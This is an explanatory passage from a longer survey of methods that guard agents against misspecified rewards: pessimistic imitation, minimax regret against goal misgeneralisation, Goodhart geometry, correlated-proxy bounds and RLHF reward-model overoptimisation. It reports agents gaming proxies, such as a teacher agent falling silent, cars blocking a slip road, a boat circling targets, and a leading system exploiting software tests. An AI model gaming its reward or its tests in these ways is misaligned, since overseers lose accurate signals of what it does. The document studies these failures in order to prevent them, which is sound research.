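With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. Its silence led to empty replies from the student, which scored a neutral 0.5 each, and most of the divergence came in the first few turns. With 10 nats, the teacher did this only some of the time. When OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations, it chose the untrained imitator over the 20-nat teacher 88.7 percent of the time and over the 10-nat teacher 84.7 percent. In longer conversations with the same total budget, empty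 replies were at least as frequent. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to monitor the total divergence over a conversation rather than the average per token.

A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour that the imitator would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 contains a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student, so the agent had probably moved further from real people than from the imitator. The experiment shows an agent using a small budget to switch permanently to a simple behaviour, silence, that people would hardly ever choose. It doesn't confirm the whole theory, since silence is simple for reasons other than maximising reward, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the systems were too weak to show the predicted failure in full.

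### A pessimistic imitator

The proposed fix replaces the average with a minimum. The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one model gives 0.7 to explaining, 0.2 to asking a question and 0.1 to staying silent, while another gives 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The minima are 0.7, 0.2 and 0, which add up to 0.9, and the imitator asks the person for help with the remaining probability of 0.1. An equally weighted average would give silence a probability of 0.05, so an agent could choose silence with a KL divergence from the imitator of only about 3 nats. Under the minimum, silence has zero probability, so choosing it would make the divergence infinite.

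If the correct model of the person is in the set, the minimum never exceeds the person's real probability for any action. The divergence from the pessimistic imitator is then at least as large as the divergence from the person, so limiting the first also limits the second. The correct model stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ if the inclusion threshold α is below δ times that model's prior. For a prior of 0.1 and a 99 percent guarantee, α must be below 0.001. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

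The guarantees about how soon the imitator becomes independent are weak. The cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum, so the questions eventually become rare. But a probability that fell in proportion to t⁻⁰·⁴, where t is the number of steps, would meet this condition and still produce about 6,600 questions in the first million steps. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) also bounds the imitator's total divergence from the person by a constant times t^(2/3), so the average per step shrinks. But with four actions, a prior of 0.1 and α = 0.001, the constant is about 10,000, so the bound on the average falls below 1 nat per step only after about a trillion steps.

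Cohen and colleagues could not test the pessimistic imitator because nobody knows how to approximate it efficiently. They also accept that an agent kept close to human behaviour may give up much of what a superhuman system could do. Training several imitators and taking the lowest of their probabilities might help. But where a catastrophe is possible, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this without a strong argument that the imitators cover all the relevant explanations of the data.

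## Minimax regret and goals that generalise wrongly

Minimax regret is the rule that picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Researchers have applied it to agents that know how their environment works but not what the reward is. More recent work applies it to cases where the trainer can score the intended goal but doesn't know which situations the agent will face.

### Uncertain rewards in a known environment

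People find it difficult to write down exact rewards, so in *Regret-Based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2009) have the user give only a range for each unknown reward. The candidate set contains every combination of values within those ranges, and the agent assigns no probabilities to these combinations.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per dirt cell, between 1 and 4 points per grass cell, and between 0 and 10 points per gravel cell. It has three routes.

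| Route | Cells crossed | Value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn | 2 dirt, 2 grass | −10 to −4 | 7 |
| Gravel | 3 dirt, 1 gravel | −13 to −3 | 9 |
| Detour | 6 dirt | −6 | 3 |

The robot can't check infinitely many candidates one by one, so it uses a method called constraint generation:

1. It finds the policy with the smallest largest regret over a short list of candidates.
2. It searches the full set for the reward that gives this policy the most regret. If that regret is larger than any on the list, it adds the reward to the list and returns to step 1.

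If the list starts with the middle of each range, the robot picks the detour, which is the best route there. The search then finds that the detour has a regret of 3 if gravel costs nothing. As the list grows, the robot switches to the lawn, then to the gravel, and finally back to the detour. With four candidates on the list, the search finds nothing worse than 3, so the robot stops. (A robot that could choose its route at random might do slightly better.)

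Step 2 takes the most computation because the search has to consider rewards and rival policies together. In later work, Regan and Boutilier speed it up using nondominated policies, which are optimal for at least one reward in the set. The strongest rival is always one of these policies. There are usually too many to list, so in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier keep a partial list, adding and removing policies while the user answers questions.

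The robot can use the same calculation to choose what to ask the user. In a bound query, it asks whether a reward is above or below some value, such as whether the penalty for gravel is at least 5 points. It scores each terrain by multiplying the width of its range by how often the chosen policy or the strongest rival encounters that terrain. The detour's strongest rival is the gravel route, so gravel scores 10 × 1 and grass scores 3 × 0, and the robot asks about gravel. If the user answers yes, the detour's largest regret falls from 3 to 2. If the user answers no, it stays at 3, and the robot asks whether the penalty is at least 2.5 points. A second no would make the gravel route the best choice, with a largest regret of 1.5.

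If the map also had a marsh that no sensible route crossed, the robot would never ask about it, however wide the range of its possible rewards. *Active Inverse Reward Design* chooses questions to reduce uncertainty about the reward, but the robot here chooses them to reduce regret, so the user can stop once the largest regret is small enough. In Regan and Boutilier's experiments, this produced near-optimal policies without a precise specification of the whole reward function. However, people have to answer questions about numbers, which they may find harder than comparing two behaviours.

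A small regret does not guarantee a good outcome. Marklund and colleagues object that measures relative to the best possible performance can't distinguish beneficial results from harmful ones. The detour's 3 points of regret could mean a slow delivery or a damaged garden. *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) addresses this by giving each candidate a threshold for acceptable performance. If the best policy for each candidate beats that candidate's threshold by at least 3 points, a policy whose largest regret is 3 is acceptable under all of them. The paper's condition for this depends on how closely some policy can match the demonstrations the candidates come from. *PAGAR* (2023) trains a policy on this principle, shifting weight towards the candidate with the largest regret when the policy does unusually badly under it.

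### Uncertain levels with a known reward

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) considers uncertainty about the environment instead of the reward. The agent trains on many levels, such as mazes with different layouts. The trainer can score the intended goal correctly on every level, so the training reward is the true reward. The agent can still misgeneralise its goal, as the CoinRun agent did.

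The problem is easier in one respect when the agent can see which level it is in, because it could in principle act optimally on every level and have no regret. When the reward is unknown, usually no policy is best under every candidate reward, so some regret is unavoidable.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use "proxy goal" for the wrong goal that an agent might learn. Unlike a proxy reward, it plays no part in training. They sort levels by how the two goals compare:

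- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal.
- A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C points short of the best possible score on the intended goal.

In the main example, a mouse has to find cheese in a maze, and the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner. A maze with the cheese in that corner is non-distinguishing, and most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing. The definitions are asymmetric between the two goals because only a level that penalises the proxy goal can train the agent out of it.

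### Three objectives on two levels

Suppose there are two levels. In level 1, the cheese is in the corner, far enough away that discounting reduces the best return to 0.2. In level 2, the cheese is right next to the mouse and the best return is 1. A mouse heading for the corner in level 2 steps on the cheese 30 percent of the time, because several routes to the corner are equally short. Level 1 makes up 99 percent of training.

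| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Training average | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the cheese | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.208 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Go to the corner | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.201 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Real training stops at a nearly optimal policy, so suppose it accepts any policy within 0.01 of the best score. Training on average value then accepts both policies, because the wrong one loses only 0.007 on average. If the agent meets only level 2 after training, the wrong policy loses 0.7 every time.

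The general theorem has the same structure. It assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training accepts any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If distinguishing levels make up at most a fraction ε of training, a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly can pass. It matches the best policy on all other levels and loses at most 1 point on each distinguishing level, so its average falls by at most ε. The theorem shows that training can end at such a policy, but whether it does depends on which behaviour the network learns more easily.

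Maximin does no better here. Both policies have a lowest value of 0.2, and nothing the mouse does in level 2 can raise it, because the mouse can't score more than 0.2 in level 1. The rule gives the agent no reason to score higher on any level than it can on the worst one. If the set includes an unsolvable maze, every policy has a lowest value of 0, so maximin ranks them all equally.

A policy's regret on a level is the best achievable return minus the policy's return. Every policy therefore has a regret of 0 on an unsolvable maze, so such mazes don't affect the choice, while a policy that ignores the nearby cheese has a regret of 0.7. With a tolerance of 0.01, only the policy that goes to the cheese passes.

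### The regret guarantee and its limits

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this protection holds for any mixture of the levels. Some policy has no regret on any level, so the minimax regret is 0. A policy within ε of that optimum has a regret of at most ε on every level, and so at most ε on average over any mixture it meets after training. How rare a level is doesn't matter, because the rule minimises the largest regret rather than the average. Conversely, a policy within ε of the best for every mixture is within ε of the minimax-regret optimum.

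The theorem bounds how much reward the agent loses but doesn't restrict what the network represents internally. It also covers only levels that the trainer can generate. If none of the available mazes had cheese outside the corner, a mouse that went to the corner would satisfy the bound.

The bound weakens when the agent can't see everything about its level. Suppose two mazes look identical, but the cheese is behind the left door in one and the right door in the other, and the mouse can open only one door. Any policy has a regret of at least 0.5 in one of them. Under minimax regret, a policy with a regret of 0.4 on some other maze is then no worse than one that solves that maze perfectly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes how, once the agent reaches the unavoidable regret in training, an adversary that maximises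 regret picks only levels where no improvement is possible, even if the agent could still improve elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a refined rule, which goes on to reduce regret on the remaining levels, can deal with this.

An unknown reward has much the same effect as an unseen door, because two candidate rewards in one maze are like two levels that look the same to the agent. The strongest form of the guarantee therefore doesn't carry over to the problem that Regan and Boutilier studied.

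### Experiments in three mazes

No practical method can search every level for the largest regret. Unsupervised environment design, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, approximates the search with an adversary that keeps choosing training levels where the agent seems to have high regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two such methods with domain randomisation, which draws levels from a fixed distribution and maximises average return.

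Both regret methods keep a store of high-regret levels for the agent to practise on. Prioritised level replay (PLR) fills it with levels drawn from the same distribution that domain randomisation uses. ACCEL also makes small random changes to stored levels, such as moving a wall. In the main experiments, these changes never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

The agent is a mouse in a maze of 13 by 13 cells, and there are three tasks:

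- **Cheese in the corner.** The mouse earns 1 point for reaching the cheese. The cheese is in the top left corner on ordinary levels and anywhere on distinguishing ones.
- **Cheese on a dish.** The cheese lies on a dish on ordinary levels and apart from it on distinguishing ones. Reaching the dish ends the episode, so a mouse that goes for the dish misses the cheese.
- **Keys and chests.** The mouse earns 1 point per chest and uses up a key to open each one. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key makes sense. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so it wastes time.

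The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001 percent to 10 percent, with 0 and 100 percent for comparison, and tested the agents on distinguishing levels. Agents trained with domain randomisation needed a share of about 10 percent to learn the intended goal in the corner and chest tasks, and about 1 percent in the dish task. At lower shares, they still did well on ordinary levels but pursued the proxy goal on distinguishing levels, which shows that they had learned the wrong goal rather than lost their skills.

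When distinguishing levels made up 1 percent of the corner task, every regret method learned the intended goal, and some did so at much lower shares. ACCEL with an exact calculation of regret, the most advanced combination, worked in all three tasks at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. The methods worked because their adversaries chose distinguishing levels far more often than they occurred in the underlying distribution.

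The regret methods took about twice as long to run, since they also have to test levels for the store. Extra training time alone doesn't seem to explain their advantage, because in the dish task domain randomisation was less robust after 1.5 billion steps than most regret methods were after 200 million.

The size of the problem depends on how the mouse's input is designed. The input recorded the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once, which made the dish easier to learn. When the researchers recorded each position once, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at low shares.

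The experiments also tested maximin by having the adversary choose the levels with the lowest return. In the corner task, about 80 percent of the levels it stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18 percent of randomly generated ordinary levels. The agents rarely received any reward to learn from, and they failed even on ordinary mazes.

### When the regret methods failed

The theorem guarantees protection however rare the distinguishing levels are, but every regret method except the best combination failed when the share of these levels in training fell below some positive threshold. PLR can only store levels it happens to draw, and ACCEL needs at least one distinguishing level to copy. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed ACCEL to move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, it found distinguishing levels even when the training distribution contained none. ACCEL then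 doesn't have to draw the right level by chance, but the designers still have to supply edits that can produce the relevant situation. Maps of the trained agents' performance also showed that some agents failed at particular cheese positions.

The worst failure came from estimating regret. Calculating it exactly requires the best possible return on each level. The researchers could work this out for small mazes, but it is normally unknown. The practical version uses the highest return the agent has achieved on the level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation in the chest task.

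Suppose the best possible score on a level with many keys is 3, but the mouse spends so long collecting keys that it has always scored 1. Its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is 2. On an ordinary level where it averages 2.5 and has once scored 3, the estimate is 0.5, so the adversary prefers the ordinary level. Chests are scarce on distinguishing levels, so the mouse seldom gets a lucky high score that would raise the estimate there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think ACCEL's extra flexibility then hurts its performance, because it lets the adversary follow the biased estimate further.

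### Better estimates of regret

Other estimates of regret miss different failures. One trains a second agent and takes the difference between the two agents' scores, which is 0 if both agents ignore the cheese. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more direct method that trains a new policy to solve each level under consideration, and notes that this takes a lot of computation when training is long. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) calls misestimation a fundamental challenge for the field, because an adversary may concentrate on levels where the agent does badly by chance and overlook informative ones.

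Some methods choose levels by learnability instead of regret. Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate, so it is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses this score because earlier work found that the usual regret estimates correlate poorly with learnability. The score has a serious gap, however, because it overlooks levels where a wrongly generalised goal makes the agent fail every time. A level scores 0.21 if a mouse reaches the cheese by accident 30 percent of the time, but 0 if the mouse always walks past the cheese, even though its regret is then as large as possible.

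*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating regret from the agent's own predictions of its return. Suppose the agent expects 0.3 at the start of a level, later reaches a spot where it expects 0.9, and then wanders off. If its predictions are accurate, the level is deterministic, and discounting is negligible, a return of at least 0.9 was possible, so its regret is at least 0.6. This estimate can identify a hard level before the agent has ever scored highly on it. In the paper's experiments, it outperformed the usual estimates, especially when combined with an adversary that builds the maze while the agent explores.

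Mead and colleagues want to find mazes that demand more skill, such as those where the agent has to fetch a key to unlock a door. Their estimate may work less well when the agent has learned a wrong goal. A mouse that has only found cheese in the corner has no reason to expect a high return when it passes cheese elsewhere, so its predictions may not rise there. Inaccurate predictions can make unsolvable levels look promising, so the method scores any level the agent has never solved 0. That rule would also discard a maze where the mouse always ignores the cheese.

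*TRACED* (2025) instead adds a term to a standard regret estimate to account for errors in predicting how the environment changes, and proves that this can tighten the bound on the estimate's worst-case error. This helps when the agent misunderstands its environment, but the mouse that heads for the corner may understand the maze and still pursue the wrong goal.

Even an exact calculation of regret depends on the reward being right on the levels that the adversary finds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume this, but acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such rare cases. If they are, the method could make matters worse. Suppose a trainer used it with points in the CoastRunners boat race as the reward. On a course with a lagoon, a boat earns fewer points by finishing the race than by circling the targets, so finishing has a high measured regret. The adversary would pick more courses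 with lagoons, and training would teach the boat to circle. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain on distinguishing levels, which would bring back the unavoidable regret of an agent that doesn't know its reward.

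## Guarding against every reward that resembles the proxy

Designers can treat every reward function that resembles the proxy closely enough as a candidate for the true reward, instead of inferring candidates from data. They then have to define "closely enough", for example by the angle between the two reward functions or by their correlation under a reference policy.

### The angle between two rewards

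According to Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of why this happens to trained agents. Like BROIL, it describes a policy by its occupancy measure, which lists the discounted frequency of each action in each state. A reward function assigns a weight to each frequency, and these weights define the direction in which value rises fastest. The possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces, and the best policy is the point farthest in that direction.

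The angle between two such directions, after removing any part that no policy can affect, measures how much the rewards differ. At 0 degrees, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

Suppose a delivery robot can take the road, take a shortcut or stay in the depot. The proxy gives these options 3, 4 and −1 points, and the true reward gives them 4, 2 and 0. The angle between the two rewards is 41 degrees. The robot starts by choosing at random, and training changes the probabilities in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

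| Stage of training | Road | Shortcut | Depot | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Depot reaches zero | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0 | 3.56 | 2.89 |
| End | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.00 | 2.00 |

At first the robot shifts probability away from the depot, which is the worst option under both rewards, so both values rise. Once the depot's probability reaches zero, the proxy value can rise only if the robot shifts probability from the road to the shortcut, which lowers the true value.

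The same thing can happen in larger problems. If the angle is below 90 degrees and training starts inside the solid, the first stretch always raises the true value. When the path hits a face, it has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true value. Later turns take the path further from the proxy's direction, so the risk grows with more optimisation. The risk is lower when the angle is small.

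Karwowski and colleagues trained agents in small simulated environments on randomly generated pairs of rewards. The true value rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. People don't write proxies at random, so this figure may not apply to real ones.

### When to stop training

If the designers know that the angle is at most θ, they can stop training before any reward within that angle starts to fall. The rule is to stop at the first step for which

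proxy gain / distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy

If a step's proxy gain per unit of distance between the two occupancy measures is below the threshold, the step points so far from the proxy that some reward within angle θ of the proxy must decrease. In the example, the proxy's length is 3.74 after subtracting its average, so the threshold for 41 degrees is 2.45. The first stretch gains 3.74 per unit of distance and the second gains 0.71, which is below the threshold, so training stops when the depot's probability reaches zero, at a true value of 2.89.

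Provided that the gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking, this is the point on the path with the highest worst-case value. Karwowski and colleagues also give a score for searching all policies, not just those on the path:

score = movement along the proxy − tan θ × movement at right angles to it

In the example, with movement measured from the random starting policy, the best score belongs to the same mixture of road and shortcut.

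The rule prevented a fall in true value in all of their experiments, but it gave up an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss was smaller for small angles. Setting θ too low removes the protection. If the robot's designers assumed 10 degrees, the threshold would be 0.65 and training would continue until it reached the shortcut.

Readers raised two objections in the comments on a blog post about the paper, which has the same title, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. One is that the rule would probably stop training too early to be useful. For example, an agent learning to run right in a platform game at first also falls into more pits, so a reward for falling into pits initially rises with the proxy and later falls. Someone pointed out in reply that limiting the angle can exclude rewards so opposed to the proxy.

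John Wentworth raises the more serious objection that Goodhart's law concerns proxies that stop resembling the goal at all in new situations. When the British paid for dead snakes, people began to farm snakes, and the payments no longer tracked what the British wanted. One of the paper's authors accepts that the angle gives equal weight to every state and action, whereas people judge a proxy by the behaviour they have seen. Two rewards can look close on that behaviour but be far apart in angle.

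### Correlation under a reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* instead measures resemblance on the behaviour of a reference policy. The candidates are all rewards that have a correlation of r with the proxy under that policy. In the paper, optimising the proxy counts as reward hacking only if it leads to a lower true reward than the reference policy gets.

In one of the paper's examples, a few self-driving cars share a simulated motorway with human drivers. The designers want short journeys, so they reward average speed, which is a good proxy as long as the cars drive much as people do. Cars trained on this reward block the slip road, which speeds up traffic on the motorway but leaves the cars behind them waiting indefinitely.

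In a simplified version, r = 0.8 and each reward is standardised to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy.

| Situation | Share of time, reference policy | Share of time, new policy | Proxy reward | Worst-case true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast motorway, slip road blocked | 25% | 60% | 1 | −0.05 |
| Fast motorway, slip road moving | 25% | 20% | 1 | 1.65 |
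| Slow motorway | 50% | 20% | −1 | −0.80 |

Let P be the proxy and R the true reward. Let L be the new policy's share of each situation divided by the reference policy's share, here 2.4, 0.8 and 0.4. The proxy gain g is the new policy's average proxy reward, 0.6. The χ² divergence, which measures how far the new policy departs from the reference policy, is the variance of L under the reference policy, 0.68. The worst case follows in four steps:

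1. The new policy's average true reward equals the average of L × R under the reference policy.
2. The true reward splits into a part that follows the proxy and a remainder: R = rP + √(1−r²) U. Here U has an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with P.
3. The ratio splits in the same way: L = 1 + gP + √(χ²−g²) D, where D has the same properties as U.
4. In the average of the product, everything cancels except r·g and √(1−r²) · √(χ²−g²) times the correlation between U and D. That correlation can't be lower than −1.

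The result is

worst-case true gain = r·g − √(1−r²) · √(χ²−g²)

For the motorway this is 0.48 − 0.6 × 0.57 = 0.14 standard deviations above the reference policy. The reward that produces it is

R = rP − √(1−r²) · (L − 1 − gP) / √(χ²−g²)

This reward is low wherever the new policy spends more time than its proxy gain accounts for. In the table, it makes a blocked slip road almost worthless and a moving one valuable, a distinction that average speed does not capture.

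Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) give a longer derivation of the same formula in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. The earlier paper *Correlated Proxies* proved a looser bound, (g − √((1−r²)χ²)) / r. The next table compares the two bounds for three policies.

| Proxy gain g | χ² | Worst case, r = 0.8 | Looser bound, r = 0.8 | Worst case, r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
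| 2 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 13 | 1.2 | 1.05 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 41 | 0.2 | 0.20 | −1.6 |

At r = 0.8, raising the proxy gain from 3 to 4 cuts the guaranteed gain from 1.2 to 0.2, because the policy has to move much further from the reference policy. At r = 0.6, the policy with the smallest proxy gain of the three has the best guarantee.

Both bounds are positive only if g² exceeds (1−r²)χ². This threshold is 36 percent of χ² at r = 0.8. At r = 0.3 it is 91 percent, so almost all of the change in behaviour has to be in the direction that the proxy rewards.

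The two bounds can rank policies differently. A policy with g = 1.3 and χ² = 1.69 has no movement at right angles to the proxy, so its worst case at r = 0.8 is 1.04, slightly better than the 1.0 of the first policy in the table. The looser bound is only 0.65 for this policy, compared with 0.82 for the first, because it penalises all movement away from the reference policy.

The geometry is the same as in the stopping rule, except that each situation is weighted by how often it occurs under the reference policy. The correlation is the cosine of an angle, so 0.8 corresponds to 37 degrees. A maximin agent also needs a zero point and a scale, which are fixed here because the reference policy scores 0 under every candidate and every candidate has the same standard deviation. If no other policy guarantees a score above 0, the agent keeps to the reference policy.

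### Heavy-tailed errors and the choice of χ²

Developers of language models usually limit the KL divergence, which depends on the logarithm of L and so grows more slowly than χ² when a policy does something the reference policy hardly ever does. Suppose the reference policy blocks the slip road 1 percent of the time and the new policy blocks it 20 percent of the time. The KL divergence is then 0.43 nats and χ² is 3.6. If the reference policy blocked it only 0.01 percent of the time, the KL divergence would roughly triple to 1.34 nats, while χ² would rise to about 400.

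This matters most when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, with extreme errors much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose that under the reference policy, the probability that the proxy overrates an outcome by at least t points is 1/t³. Errors of at least 1,000 points then have a probability of one in a billion. A policy that produces them 1 percent of the time gains at least about 10 points from errors alone, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the reference policy. A policy that produces errors of at least a million points 0.1 percent of the time gains at least about 1,000 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.03 nats. Limiting KL divergence therefore does not limit how much proxy reward an agent can gain from errors.

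If the errors are normally distributed, an agent can raise the average error by at most √(2 × KL) standard deviations, or 0.55 for a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. With χ², the increase is at most √χ² standard deviations for any error distribution with a finite variance. The two heavy-tailed policies have χ² values of about 100,000 and a trillion, so even a weak χ² penalty would rule them out. If the variance is infinite, the correlation r is undefined and the guarantee doesn't apply.

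The other change is to compare occupancy measures instead of the actions chosen in each state. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, *Correlated Proxies* describes a policy that usually gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy. Its actions look similar to the reference policy's at every step, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The paper proves that almost no penalty based on actions alone can guarantee a minimum true reward in general.

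### Results with the χ² penalty

The paper's algorithm, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), maximises the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ². It can't calculate L directly in large environments, so it trains a second neural network, called a discriminator, to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. If the discriminator's output implies that a situation is nine times as likely under the new policy, L is about 9.

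The experiments covered five tasks, each with a proxy that had a known flaw. The pandemic proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions, and the insulin proxy measures the cost of treatment instead of the patient's health. The language model's proxy comes from a small reward model, and a larger one stands in for the true reward. The tomato grid resembles the grid with the bucket. The table gives the median true reward, and higher is better.

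| Task | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, the agent did much worse than the reference policy on every task. The χ² penalty on occupancy beat the usual KL penalty each time, though only slightly for the language model, where occupancy and actions amount to the same thing. On insulin, most of the improvement came from comparing occupancy measures, since a KL penalty on occupancy reached −48.9. In the pandemic task, a KL penalty on the states visited scored −10.24, better than any χ² penalty. These figures use the best penalty strength for each method,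 which the researchers could identify only because they knew the true reward.

### The Max-Min method

Liu and colleagues train the agent directly on the worst-case formula. In each round, their Max-Min method runs the current policy, standardises the proxy rewards, trains the discriminator to estimate L and updates the policy to raise its worst-case value. The formula already gives the worst reward for any policy, so the method doesn't need to train an adversary to find it.

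A second version, Linear Max-Min, considers only rewards that are weighted sums of known features with no negative weights. This excludes rewards that nobody could have meant, and designers can inspect the worst-case weights to see which features the policy is vulnerable to. The calculation requires features that vary independently under the reference policy. It would therefore fail for the two Lavaland sensors that always agreed in training, although a pessimistic agent needs to consider that kind of ambiguity.

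On the same five tasks, Max-Min had better worst-case returns than ORPO and was competitive on the true reward. The worst-case comparison favours Max-Min because it uses the same formula and r that Max-Min was trained on. A fairer test scored the traffic and pandemic policies on 1,000 randomly drawn sets of feature weights at each of several correlations. Max-Min had the highest average score and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations, and Linear Max-Min did best at a few.

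Linear Max-Min lost much of its advantage when the worst-case reward could use features missing from training, such as political cost. Max-Min, which doesn't depend on a list of features, hardly got worse.

Some of the improvement over ORPO came from better training of the discriminator. The original version trained it only briefly in each round, and the agent still visited situations that the reference policy rarely or never encountered. Training the discriminator longer, without changing ORPO's objective, greatly reduced these visits and improved worst-case returns. It also increased the running time on the insulin task from about 7 hours to 37.

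### Choosing the correlation

All these guarantees depend on r or θ, which the designers have to supply. A lower bound on the correlation is enough, because the worst case for any policy with a positive proxy gain improves as r rises. For example, a guarantee calculated for r = 0.6 also holds if the real correlation is 0.8. A guarantee calculated with too high an r may not hold, as the last row of the table of bounds shows.

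Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data, or by comparing the proxy with expensive expert judgements. Liu and colleagues tried values of r from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. They chose 0.3 for traffic, 0.4 for the tomatoes and the language model, 0.7 for the pandemic and 0.9 for insulin. They acknowledge that there is no principled method for choosing r. Tuning r sets how cautious the agent is, but provides no evidence that the true reward is in the candidate set.

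A correct r gives useful information about behaviour somewhat different from the reference policy's, but the formula also guards against candidate rewards whose correlation with r disappears or reverses there. The downside of this caution grows with χ². In situations the reference policy never meets, L is infinite and a candidate can assign any penalty. The agent therefore has to avoid all such situations, including those that contain gold rather than lava.

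Even under the reference policy, designers can misestimate r from a sample. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward except for an error of 1,000 points that occurs once in a million observations, and the true reward has a standard deviation of 1. The true correlation between them is 0.71. But a sample of 10,000 observations has a 99 percent chance of containing no such error, in which case the designers would estimate a correlation of 1. At r = 1 the penalty in the formula disappears, so the agent just maximises the proxy.

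## Pessimism with learned reward models for language models

Guarantees based on correlation require designers to specify how strongly the proxy correlates with the true reward. Developers of language models usually learn their proxy from human judgements, and they can use the same judgements to find where it is unreliable. A pessimistic method lowers the reward in those places, so the language model gains less by exploiting them.

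### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model, typically a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, to predict these choices. The prediction uses the exponential formula with a competence κ of 1:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

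Maximum likelihood training finds the scores r that make the recorded choices most probable. The reward model also scores answers that nobody has compared, and the accuracy of those scores depends on how well the model generalises.

The developers next train the language model to score highly, with a penalty for moving away from its reference policy:

maximise: average r − λ × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

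The best solution multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(r/λ), then rescales the results so they add up to 1. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation. If one answer scores 3 points more than another, its relative probability rises by a factor of 20 when λ is 1, but only 1.35 when λ is 10.

Best-of-N sampling needs no further training. The language model writes N answers, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The KL divergence from the reference policy is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 nats for 16 answers and 8.4 nats for 12,500.

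### Overoptimisation in 2023 and now

Reward-model overoptimisation occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. The model is fairly accurate on typical answers, but a search for the highest score also finds answers that the model scores too highly, an example of the optimiser's curse.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured this systematically. Asking people to judge the answers at every stage of training would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled the comparisons used to train smaller reward models and scored the final answers. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) describe the result in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* and reproduce it with other models. The gold score rises at first, then often falls as the policy moves away from its starting point. Larger reward models and more data reduced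 the problem but didn't remove it.

Those curves come from older models, but newer reward models show the same pattern. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used three reward models, two of them from 2025, to choose among N answers to school mathematics problems. With each model, accuracy rose and then fell as N grew to 512. With the best of the three, accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent at N = 512. This evidence is more direct than the 2023 curves because a mathematics problem has a known answer, so no gold model is needed. Leading systems also still exploit flaws in how they are scored, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol, although those flaws were in software tests rather than in a learned model of human preferences.

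### Why the best fit can mislead a policy

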